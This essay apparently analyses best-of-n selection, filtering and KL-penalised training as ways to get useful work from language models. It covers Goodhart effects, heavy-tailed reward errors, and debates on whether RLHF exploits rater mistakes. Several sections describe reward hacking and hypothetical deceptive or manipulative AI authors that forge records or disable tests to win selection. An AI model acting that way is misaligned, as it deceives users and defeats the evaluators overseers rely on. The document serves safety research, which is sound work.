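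*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. At large $n$, accuracy depends only on the upper tails of the two score distributions. Because these conditions differ, accuracy can rise and then fall as $n$ grows, or fall and then rise.

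If both sets of scores follow bell curves, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean $\mu_c>\mu_w$ but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

$$\ln n^\star=\tfrac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the standard deviations differ by half a point. If correct answers lead by two points on average, $n^\star$ is about 3,000, but if they lead by one point, it is about 7. The formula ignores how rare correct answers are, and it estimates where the two maxima cross rather than the best $n$, so it gives only a rough idea of when to stop.

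To see whether real evaluators behave like this, Yano and colleagues used several highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Best-of-n often improved much more slowly than a perfect selector would have, and in some settings it levelled off or got worse. Some answers came from old models such as Pythia-12B, and the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. The study therefore shows that the pattern doesn't require deception, but its results can't be used to estimate how often wrong answers from current models get the highest score.

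*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. It also proves that as $n$ grows, the average true value of the selected sample either keeps moving in one direction or reverses direction exactly once.

The curve does turn once in the graded example, near $n=240$, but the theorem is too general because it claims this for any bounded measure of true value. Suppose one project in a million is a real success that outranks even the fakes. Best-of-n would return a real success 72% of the time at $n=240$, about 1% of the time at $n=10{,}000$, and almost always at $n=10$ million. A falling curve therefore doesn't prove that more samples would never help, although few users could draw enough samples to find out.

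### Prompting for success

A user can ask for a success in the prompt instead of discarding failures. *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good* describes one way to train a model for this. People rate texts, developers put each rating before its text, and the model learns to predict the combined sequence. When a prompt begins with a high rating, the model continues with the kind of text that people would rate highly.

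If the model predicted perfectly, prompting it with a rating would give the same distribution of samples as filtering on that rating, with the same share of fakes. To get a result that one sample in a million achieves, a user who filters has to draw about a million samples, so they know how strongly they are selecting. With the prompt, they draw only one sample, whose probability may be a million times what it was without the prompt. The n-times bound doesn't limit this increase, because the prompt changes the distribution before any sample is drawn. The rating in the prompt is also only part of the predicted text, and no evaluator has looked at the sample.

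Hubinger and colleagues see an advantage in requesting a particular score, because a user can ask for one the model is able to reach instead of the highest possible one. But a user can just as easily ask for a score far above anything in the training data, which they think could make this method more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly. *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good* favours the method for language models but concedes that it still exploits human raters, and does so more as the requested score becomes more extreme.

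### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. If the developers reward only the score, the optimal model only produces the top-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If the top-scoring output is a fake, the model will produce it every time.

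Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. With score $r(x)$ and original distribution $p(x)$, the best possible model is then

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats, is short. For any model $\pi$, the penalised objective equals $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and this is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the score as evidence. Filtering is another way to sample from an updated distribution of this kind.

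If the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, training multiplies the probability of real and faked successes by the same factor, so fakes still make up 9.1% of successes. With graded scores, the share of fakes changes with the gap between their scores and those of real successes. If fakes score 0.2 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds that a success is fake rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the share of fakes rises to 42%.

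Unlike KL-penalised training, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a fake that scores slightly higher than the other samples does as well as one that scores far higher. But Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, showed that best-of-n is essentially equivalent to KL-penalised training on a transformed score that keeps the same order. This is because the factor $nu^{n-1}$ from earlier is proportional to $e^{(n-1)\ln u}$, which is what training would produce with $\ln u$ as the score and $\beta=1/(n-1)$. Since $\ln u$ can't exceed zero, even an extremely high raw score has a limited effect.

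Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a score meant to reflect people's preferences. In a comment on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), LawrenceC imagines a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. If we sample only from sentences scoring above 99, the chance of drawing the adversarial one is about one in 10,000. If we instead choose the best of 100 samples, the n-times bound means the chance is also at most about one in 10,000.

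With penalised training, $\beta$ would have to be about 7,200 to bring the adversarial sentence down to a 50% chance. At that setting, the best ordinary sentence would be only about 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training would have achieved almost nothing. Capping scores at 100 would solve this particular problem, and Hubinger and colleagues also recommend bounded rewards.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original, without being any more useful. The KL penalty depends on how far probabilities move, not on how extreme the exploited scores are. The two open reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, so this may be more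 of a risk with other evaluators.

Real training may not reach the ideal distribution. Hubinger and colleagues point out that models trained this way often settle on a narrow range of outputs, which the ideal result doesn't predict. Even if training does amount to applying a condition, developers may not know which one. A reward for helpfulness fits "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well.

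### Does filtering preserve the link with real success better than training?

Buck argued in a post that RLHF is no worse than prompting or filtering as a way to get useful work out of a model. A commenter named davidad disagreed. Human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". But in ordinary text, the features that impress raters tend to accompany real quality, and a model trained to predict text retains some of that correlation. According to davidad, reinforcement learning breaks the correlation by optimizing directly for whatever impresses raters, whereas filtering keeps it, so samples that pass a filter are more likely to be as good as they look.

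Buck accepted that raters make such mistakes and that the correlation exists, but doubted that training is worse than best-of-n. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of training is the original distribution reweighted by score, and Buck saw no reason why this should generally cause more problems. Which method does worse at a given score would depend on how scores relate to true value. Buck was not entirely satisfied with this reply because it relies on the penalty.

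Filtering, best-of-n and ideal penalised training all multiply a sample's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Among samples with the same score, the mix of real and faked successes therefore stays the same as in the base distribution. In this sense, all three methods preserve the link between score and real success. But if most top-scoring samples in the base distribution are fake, a user who selects for the top score will still mostly get fakes.

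Sam Marks, another commenter, gave an example in which training does break the link. A model mixes three components. One makes its output both true and persuasive, one makes it only true, and one makes it only persuasive. The evaluator measures only persuasiveness.

Suppose the components start with equal weights, each has a standard deviation of 1, and the persuasive-only component averages 2 while the others average 1. The outputs then average 1 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth. About one sample in 59 has a persuasiveness of at least 2, and those at exactly 2 average 1.17 for truth, so filtering improves both. If training can only change the weights, it will put all the weight on the persuasive-only component, which again brings persuasiveness to 2 but reduces average truth to zero.

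Paul Christiano replied that the model in this example can't represent the filtered distribution because it can only change three weights. With a KL penalty, the mismatch can arise only from a limit of this kind. Marks agreed that the limit was essential, but suspected that real networks would also have trouble matching the ideal distribution. That seems a fair concern, since training only approximates that distribution. Marks also doubted that the example explains the failures people see in practice, because best-of-n produces such failures too, but wouldn't in this example.

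Erik Jenner made a similar point with two correlated quantities, apparent score and true value. If their correlation is 0.5, the sample with the highest apparent score out of 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in apparent score and about 1.6 in true value. Training, unlike filtering, could raise the apparent score of every output by 3.2 standard deviations and leave true value unchanged, though it won't necessarily do so.

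However, Jenner also wondered whether filtering seems safer only because people rarely filter very hard. Matching a strongly trained model might take an impractical number of samples, and filtering that hard could also fail. LawrenceC thought the best of $e^{30}$ samples, or about ten trillion, was not clearly safe. Rohin Shah expected filtering to have more trouble than training with extreme outputs, because filtering can only get high scores by finding rarer samples, while training can change how the model produces outputs. Kwa and colleagues later proved a result that supports these doubts. If errors in the score are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavy tails, then as the threshold for keeping samples rises, the average true value of the kept samples eventually falls back to that of the base distribution.

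The best experimental comparison in the discussion is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. They then optimized for the smaller models' scores, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, and tracked the large model's score.

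Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, which makes KL a poor basis for comparing the two. At the same apparent score, the two methods gave similar true scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between apparent and true scores early on but reached a higher peak true score. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't improve the true score at a given KL divergence. Most runs had no explicit penalty, so a penalty can't explain the similarity between the methods. The similar true scores count against the idea that training is always much worse than filtering.

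But davidad was concerned about the gap between a rater's quick approval and what a group of researchers would conclude with unlimited time and assistance. The true score in this experiment came from a model that imitated human raters, so a training method could do well by that score and still learn to exploit mistakes that raters share. To test for that, researchers would have to compare filtered and trained outputs that raters like equally well and have experts check them far more carefully than the raters did.

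## When high scores stop indicating real success

Whether drawing more samples helps depends on why the apparent score and the true value differ. A measurement may be noisy, an evaluator may work only on ordinary samples, or someone may have tampered with the record. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which selecting for a measure can weaken its link with the goal, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects. Their basic model is a filter that keeps everything scoring above a threshold.

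### Noise, extremes, interventions and adversaries

Noise in the score causes a regressional effect. Suppose a user samples predicted clinical trials and keeps the one with the strongest result. The drug in that trial may be mediocre and look effective only because chance put the healthier patients in the treated group. The record then shows a success that did not happen, even though nobody cheated, and a repeat of the trial would probably give a weaker result. As the user samples more trials, luck typically contributes more to the strongest result, but the drug may also be better.

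An extremal effect occurs when selection reaches samples unlike those on which the evaluator proved reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are better throughout a reward model's training data, so the model still gives higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. A fake of this kind might be a very long proof that looks thorough but doesn't prove its claim.

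Drawing more samples makes extremal effects worse because larger pools contain more extreme samples. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes these effects as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, since behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger. Good results from small pools are therefore a poor guide to results from large ones.

A causal effect occurs when an action breaks the link between the score and the goal. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a teacher who raises students' grades by changing them, without teaching the students anything. Similarly, switching off the tests in a predicted software project improves the test log without improving the software. A user who only chooses among samples takes no such action, so any fakes of this kind must already be in the base distribution. Whether drawing more samples favours them depends on how the tampered records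 rank against honest ones. Training a model on the score is closer to an intervention, because it changes how the model produces samples.

Researchers don't all use "causal" in this way. Gao and colleagues apply it to a case where informative answers tend to be longer and better, but selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this case regressional or extremal, because the user selects but does not intervene.

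In an adversarial effect, another agent with different aims exploits the selection, as the manipulative AI authors in earlier sections would. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the score is the true value plus an error, and the agent ties its own aims to the error, so it gains when the error is positive and loses when it is negative. If the error averages zero, these gains and losses cancel across all samples. But high-scoring samples mostly have positive errors, so the agent benefits from the samples the user keeps. Stronger selection helps the agent more, and someone who inspected random samples might find nothing wrong.

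Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough. They warned that their results might stop holding once models became capable enough to produce such effects.

One fake can involve several of these effects. If an AI author in the predicted world disables a test suite to mislead the user, the effect is both causal and adversarial.

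### The winner's curse

Regressional effects are the easiest to calculate. Let the apparent score be $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an independent error. Suppose both follow normal distributions, or bell curves, centred on zero, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$. The average true value of samples with a given score is then

$$E[V\mid U]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,U.$$

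If true value and error have equal variance, half of any high score is error on average. With both variances equal to 1, the best of 10 samples has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. Choosing from 1,000 samples instead of 10 therefore about doubles both the winner's true value and the amount by which the user overrates it.

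Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this overrating in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the best. The chosen option tends to disappoint even if each estimate is unbiased. In their illustration, quoted in the wiki article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average, and with 30 such options it would appear to be worth about 2. Adding options only increases the disappointment here, because they all have the same true value.

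Luck alone can make many apparent successes false. In the example with equal variances, suppose a real success needs a true value of at least 2, and the record shows a success whenever the score is at least 2. Only about 8% of samples scoring exactly 2 are real successes, compared with 50% at a score of 4 and 92% at a score of 6. Most apparent successes with modest scores are therefore false, but stronger selection for high scores makes the selected successes more likely to be real.

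*Embedded Agency* describes regressional effects as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the equal-variance example, the correction is to halve every score. The user can then judge whether the winner is likely to be good enough, but the same sample still wins. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others, for example because some programs ran on three tests and others on three hundred.

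In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the winner's average true value can't fall as $n$ grows if the errors are independent and log-concave, meaning the logarithm of their probability density never curves upwards. Normal errors satisfy this condition. If the true value has a maximum, normal errors let best-of-n approach it, but very slowly. When true values are spread continuously up to the maximum, squaring a large $n$, for example from a thousand to a million, removes only about 30% of the remaining gap.

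### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. Kwa and colleagues use a standard definition, under which $X$ has a heavy (upper) tail if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0.$$

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve as $x$ grows. Power laws have heavy tails, and normal distributions have light ones.

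Two independent quantities can add up to 10 or more because both are moderately large or because one is very large, and their distributions determine which is more likely. If each is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, both exceeding 5 is about five billion times as likely as either one exceeding 10. If each instead exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, either one exceeding 10 is about 30 times as likely as both exceeding 5.

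The same reasoning applies to a score made up of true value and error. If both have light tails, a very high score usually means the sample is both good and lucky. But if the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, a very high score usually means only that the error was huge.

### Why heavy-tailed errors undo selection

In symbols, the result of Kwa and colleagues about filtering with an ever higher threshold $t$ is

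$$\lim_{t\to\infty}E[V\mid X+V\ge t]=E[V].$$

They call this return to the unselected average catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem assumes that the error $X$ and the true value $V$ are independent and that $V$ has a finite average. The error must be subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very large number about twice as often as a single error does. This is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. The error's tail must also be sufficiently heavier than the true value's, meaning that for some $p>1$, $t^p\,P(V>t)$ becomes negligible compared with $P(X>t)$ as $t$ grows.

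The proof divides the samples that pass a high threshold into four groups by their true value:

- Very bad samples are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error than other samples to pass.
- Samples with ordinary true values need an error of about $t$. The error's tail is so flat there that a somewhat better sample has almost the same chance of passing as a somewhat worse one.
- Some samples pass with a fairly large true value and a fairly large error. This takes two unlikely events, so it is much rarer than passing through one huge error.
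- Samples whose true value is near $t$ or above it are also much rarer than huge errors, because the true value has the lighter tail.

Almost all the passing samples are therefore ordinary ones, and selection has hardly changed their distribution. Suppose errors exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. Raising a sample's true value from 0 to 1 then makes it 1.37 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10, but only 1.03 times as likely to pass a threshold of 100. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same improvement makes it nearly 15,000 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10.

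By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true value and its tail is light enough, the average true value of the passing samples grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided the true value itself has no upper limit.

Exponential tails lie between these cases. One more unit of true value multiplies the chance of passing by a fixed factor, however high the threshold. The results of Gui and colleagues imply that the benefit of drawing more samples then levels off. Suppose 1% of samples are real successes worth 1, the rest are failures worth 0, and the factor is 55. The winner is then a real success at most about 36% of the time, however many samples the user draws.

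Gui and colleagues also prove a version of the heavy-tailed result for best-of-n, assuming that the true value is bounded. In the example with equal variances, suppose that one sample in 1,000 also receives an enormous positive error, regardless of its true value. Whenever the pool contains such a sample, the winner is a random draw from the base distribution.

| $n$ | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, with rare huge errors |
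|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The decline begins sooner when the errors have a heavier tail. Gui and colleagues calculated the best number of samples when samples succeed half the time and errors follow Student's t, a family of heavy-tailed distributions. It was 11 with three degrees of freedom and 22 to 24 with five, which gives a lighter tail. In a separate simulation with 30 degrees of freedom, the true value was still rising at $n=512$, so few users would ever reach the decline.

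Best-of-n limits how far the score can rise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study scores whose tails fall roughly like $e^{-x^\theta}$, which are heavy-tailed when $\theta$ is below 1. The winner's average score can grow only about as fast as $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$, whereas under a KL penalty the average score may become arbitrarily large. This limit helps someone who uses the score as a number, such as a developer training on it, but a user can't tell from it whether the winner's success is real.

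### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random text fragments with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores were close to normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for the Llama texts. The distribution of Starling's scores for the random strings was ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

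They also searched for texts that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one they found scored only moderately better than ordinary text, and Llama would write it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$, so best-of-n would never draw it. Producing it 1% of the time would raise a model's average score by less than 0.03 and its KL divergence from Llama by about 13 nats.

These results are only partly reassuring. A sample of 16,000 texts can't reveal much about fakes rarer than one in 16,000, and Kwa and colleagues accept that a stronger search might have found worse examples. The tail of the score is also only indirect evidence about the tail of the error.

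In experiments that Gao and colleagues reported in 2022, the true score rose and then fell as selection got stronger. For best-of-n, it closely followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. If errors had been light-tailed and independent of true value, the true score should have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to extremal effects. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on true value, though they also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

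Errors that depend on the true value can make high scores as misleading as heavy-tailed errors can. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre samples, those with true values between −1 and 1, and is exact for all others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre samples, because only these can have a large error, so the average true value among the highest-scoring samples returns to zero.

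Gui and colleagues generalise this to normal errors that spread most widely at one level of true value. As $n$ grows, the winner's true value approaches that level, so if the worst samples have the noisiest scores, strong enough selection will choose them. In simulations, best-of-$n$ could do worse than a random choice with 512 or fewer samples, and one of the evaluators that failed this way had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

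Their tests on real data covered 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all involving programming, answers in the top eighth of scores were less likely to be correct than the average answer. In one of the six, accuracy peaked at two samples, and in three others it fell from the start. Accuracy with Starling-7B fell by about 17 percentage points between one sample and 32, although Kwa and colleagues had found light-tailed scores in the same model family. The spread of the top scores did not help predict which combinations would fail, because that requires knowing which high-scoring answers are wrong.

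### Do fakes behave like heavy-tailed errors?

A fake can be treated as a heavy-tailed error because a forger can report any score, whereas physical instruments and honest procedures limit the size of ordinary measurement errors. Even rare fakes can matter. Gui and colleagues prove that if a fixed fraction of the errors, however small, comes from a sufficiently heavy-tailed distribution, the winner's true value eventually returns to the average without selection.

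Such a fraction would also be hard to detect. If it is one in a million, it can change the average true value of the best of 10,000 samples by at most 1% of the possible range.

A forger who wants to be believed has reasons not to exaggerate, because an extraordinary claim attracts attention and attempts to repeat the work. A predictor that imitates human fraud may therefore produce mostly modest fakes, which the best real successes would outrank in a large pool. A manipulative AI author that expects best-of-n selection is less likely to produce modest fakes, since only the top-scoring sample is selected.

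True values may also have heavy tails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls cases "benign" when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, because optimising the score remains useful. Research may be like this if a few projects are worth far more than all the others. An extreme score would then usually belong to an extreme success. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) covers the opposite case, in which both tails follow power laws and the error's is heavier. Among the top scores, a higher score then tends to go with a lower true value.

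The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Someone with a real success has little reason to forge one, so forged scores mostly belong to failures. This dependence can make the result worse than the theorem predicts. In the earlier example where every fake outscored every real success, the highest-scoring of 10,000 samples was a real success less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 1% for a single random sample. Independent heavy-tailed errors would only have brought the rate back down to 1%.

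For outcomes that either succeed or fail, Gui and colleagues give a formula that requires neither independence nor any particular tail:

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})}\times\frac{p(\text{score}\mid\text{success})}{p(\text{score}\mid\text{failure})}.$$

This is the odds formula for a pass/fail check, applied to each score separately. If failures, including faked successes, become more common relative to real successes as the score rises, the highest scores are the least trustworthy, even when those scores aren't extreme. This seems a better way to think about fakes than the heavy-tailed theorem, which is mainly useful as a warning that ordinary-looking evaluators can fail under strong selection.

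### Scores with a maximum

Many evaluators have a maximum score, such as passing every test or getting ten out of ten. A fake can't score higher than a real success that reaches this maximum, so the chance of selecting a fake depends on how often fakes and real successes each reach it.

In the running example, 1,000 of every 100,000 predicted projects are real successes and 100 are fakes. If a judge gives full marks to 20% of the real successes, 90% of the fakes and no other projects, about 31% of the projects with full marks are fake. If the judge instead gives full marks to 90% of the real successes and 20% of the fakes, about 2% are fake. As with a pass/fail check, drawing more samples doesn't change either figure, as long as the user breaks ties at random.

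This works because many samples share the top score. But some evaluators approach their maximum score without reaching it, and seldom give two samples the same score. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyses scores between 0 and 1 by taking the reciprocal of each score's distance from 1, so that 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000. The transformed scores keep their original order but have no upper limit, and they can follow a power law.

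Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so squeezing unlimited scores into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't make it any safer. Yano and colleagues show that when correct and incorrect answers have the same maximum score, correct answers come to dominate if their best scores approach that maximum sufficiently faster than those of incorrect answers. Capping scores, by contrast, creates ties between samples that the evaluator would otherwise have ranked.

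A cut-off also hides real differences between outcomes above it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades stocks, where a few very large gains and losses matter a lot. If the score stops rising at a moderate profit, the system has no incentive to earn more. In research, a cut-off would give a major discovery the same score as a modest one.

Fakes may well reach a maximum more often than real successes do, since invented records can be tidier than honest ones.

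## Feeding selected results into the next prediction

The procedures so far select once, from a fixed base distribution. Many users instead work in rounds. They draw several continuations of a project, keep the best one, add it to the prompt and draw again, so each round after the first samples from a distribution that earlier selection has changed.

### Selection in every round

Suppose a user predicts a research project in five stages, drawing ten continuations at each stage and keeping the one with the highest score. By the n-times bound, selection can make a continuation up to 10 times as likely at each stage. The probability of a trajectory (one particular sequence of five continuations) is the product of its five stage probabilities, so selection can raise it by a factor of up to $10^5$, or 100,000.

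This takes 50 draws. If the user instead drew 50 complete projects and kept the best, no trajectory could become more than 50 times as likely. But a complete project is five times as long as a stage, so for the same amount of generated text, the user could draw only ten complete projects, and no trajectory could become more than 10 times as likely.

KL divergence grows more slowly because it adds up over rounds instead of multiplying. Beirami and colleagues extend their bounds to this kind of selection, which they call blockwise best-of-n. Five rounds of best-of-10 produce a KL divergence of at most 7.0 nats, compared with at most 2.9 for a single best-of-50. A single selection would have to choose from about 3,000 complete projects to have the same 7.0 bound.

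A trajectory gets near the 100,000-fold increase only if it needs a rare draw in every round and the evaluator ranks that draw first each time. The table assumes that the evaluator always prefers the outcome in question.

| What the outcome needs | No selection | Best of 10 projects | Best of 50 projects | Five rounds of best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-in-ten draw in every round | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 12% |
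| A one-in-1,000 draw in one particular round | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| A one-in-1,000 draw in any of the five rounds | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 4.9% |

An example of the first row is a project whose reports exaggerate a little more at each stage because the user always keeps the most impressive one. Selection raises the probability of this trajectory by a factor of about 12,000. This is below the bound because a pool of ten often contains several one-in-ten draws, and the user can keep only one. The factor gets closer to the bound for rarer draws, but a trajectory that needs five of them is still too improbable to matter.

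If somebody tampers with an instrument just once during a project, that project belongs in one of the other two rows. For these fakes, five rounds of best-of-10 are no worse than choosing among ten complete projects.

Selecting in rounds can favour real successes, because they often need several things to go well in a row. Suppose a real success needs a one-in-ten draw at each of five stages, while a fake needs only a one-in-1,000 invention at the last stage. Without selection, 99% of apparent successes are fake. With best-of-10 selection at every stage, the user gets a real success about 12% of the time and a fake 1% of the time, even if the invention outscores everything else in the last round. Only about 8% of apparent successes are then fake. This requires an evaluator that can recognise good early work. If it selects early work for being impressive instead, it will favour gradual exaggeration.

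### Why a predicted result makes a risky starting point

Hubinger and colleagues object to feeding one run's output into the next, and their objection doesn't depend on how many samples the user draws. Suppose a predictor writes the paper that a research group would publish after a year. The user puts this paper into a new prompt dated today and asks for the following year's work. The predictor must now account for a year of research appearing overnight, which is less likely than the same research appearing over a year.

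Each further link makes the starting condition less likely to arise honestly, while the probability that a deceiver already exists and has forged everything stays about the same. Eventually the honest explanation becomes no more probable than the deceiver. If the deceiver's probability is one in a thousand, as in the earlier example, this takes only three links that would each arise honestly one time in ten, even without counting the extra improbability of research appearing overnight.

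Hubinger and colleagues expect this to reach a limit when the predictor correctly concludes that a predictor like itself wrote the research. They still consider that situation dangerous, because the first predictor may not expect the other to be trustworthy.

The argument depends on the model treating its prompt as evidence about the world. That seems less true of a model trained to continue from its own notes, because its training included many such prompts and it can account for them without a deceiver. For a pure predictor, the argument is as sound as the assumption that an almost all-powerful deceiver exists.

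To stay above the floor, Hubinger and colleagues prefer the parallel runs described earlier. Parallel runs rule out long chains of thought and most forms of factored cognition, in which different model calls solve parts of a problem and pass their answers to one another.

Their estimate that a user will meet a deceptive agent after roughly $1/p$ independent runs is an average, so a user can meet one sooner. If $p$, the chance of a deceptive agent in each run, is 1%, the chance of having met one is 10% after 10 runs and 63% after 100.

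If the runs are correlated because the predictor already knows whether deceptive AI systems are common, the chance stays near 1% however many runs there are. But *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* points out that a manipulative AI could hide its traces from the internet. The predictor would then be unsure in each run whether such an AI existed, and the runs would be closer to independent.

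Hubinger and colleagues also consider taking a majority vote among similar runs. If five independent runs each have a 10% chance of being deceptive, the majority will be deceptive less than 1% of the time. The vote only helps if reading a single deceptive answer does no lasting harm, and they doubt this would be true if a superintelligence wrote the answer.

### Predicting two steps together or separately

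*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* works out when to split a plan into several predictions. Let $n$ be the predictor's probability, before any condition, that the predicted world is natural, meaning that it contains no manipulative AI. Let $x$ be the chance that a step succeeds in a natural world. The manipulative AI can make any condition hold, so once the user conditions on the step's success, the probability that the world is natural is

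$$\frac{nx}{nx+1-n}.$$

The post treats every natural prediction as a usable success and every manipulated one as a disaster. For a plan with two independent steps, predicting both in one run succeeds with probability

$$\frac{nx_1x_2}{nx_1x_2+1-n},$$

and predicting them in separate runs succeeds with probability

$$\frac{nx_1}{nx_1+1-n}\times\frac{nx_2}{nx_2+1-n}.$$

The user can also carry out one or both steps in the real world, where each succeeds with its own probability $x$. In the post's example, an easy step has a 0.9 chance of success and a hard one 0.1. The last column of the table adds a plan with two hard steps.

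| Strategy | Easy and hard step, $n=0.99$ | Easy and hard step, $n=0.5$ | Two hard steps, $n=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out both | 9.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Predict one hard step, carry out the other step | 81.7% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| Predict both together | 89.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% |
| Predict both separately | 89.8% | 4.3% | 82.5% |

With $n=0.99$, predicting the easy and hard steps together is almost exactly as good as predicting them separately. With $n=0.5$, the user does best to carry out the plan without predicting first. Predicting the steps separately helps most when both are improbable, because a joint prediction must condition on a one-in-100 event, while each separate prediction conditions only on a one-in-ten event.

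A little algebra gives the general rule. Separate runs beat a joint run when

$$x_1+x_2<2-\frac1n.$$

Predicting a plan is better than carrying it out when the plan's chance of success is below the same threshold, $2-1/n$. At $n=0.5$ the threshold is zero, so prediction never helps.

The formula for separate runs assumes that neither prompt contains the other run's result. If the user inserts the first result into the second prompt, the second run has to account for both successes. For two hard steps at $n=0.99$, the chance of avoiding manipulation in both runs then falls from 82.5% to about 45%, which is worse than predicting both steps together. The post lists how to chain predictions safely as an open question.

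A commenter on the post proposed choosing the condition at random from a list, so that a manipulative AI would not know which one to satisfy. The reply was that this works no better than a weaker condition. Suppose the list has four mutually exclusive events, each with a probability of one in eight. The AI guesses the right one a quarter of the time, so meeting the condition doubles the odds of manipulation. Conditioning on any one of the four events happening also doubles those odds.

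### When a model treats its own output as evidence

A chain of predictions can go wrong without a deceiver or any selection. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how, using a game in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

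The model correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When it has to choose a box itself, it picks at random, since it has no information about which is right. It then treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty when the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

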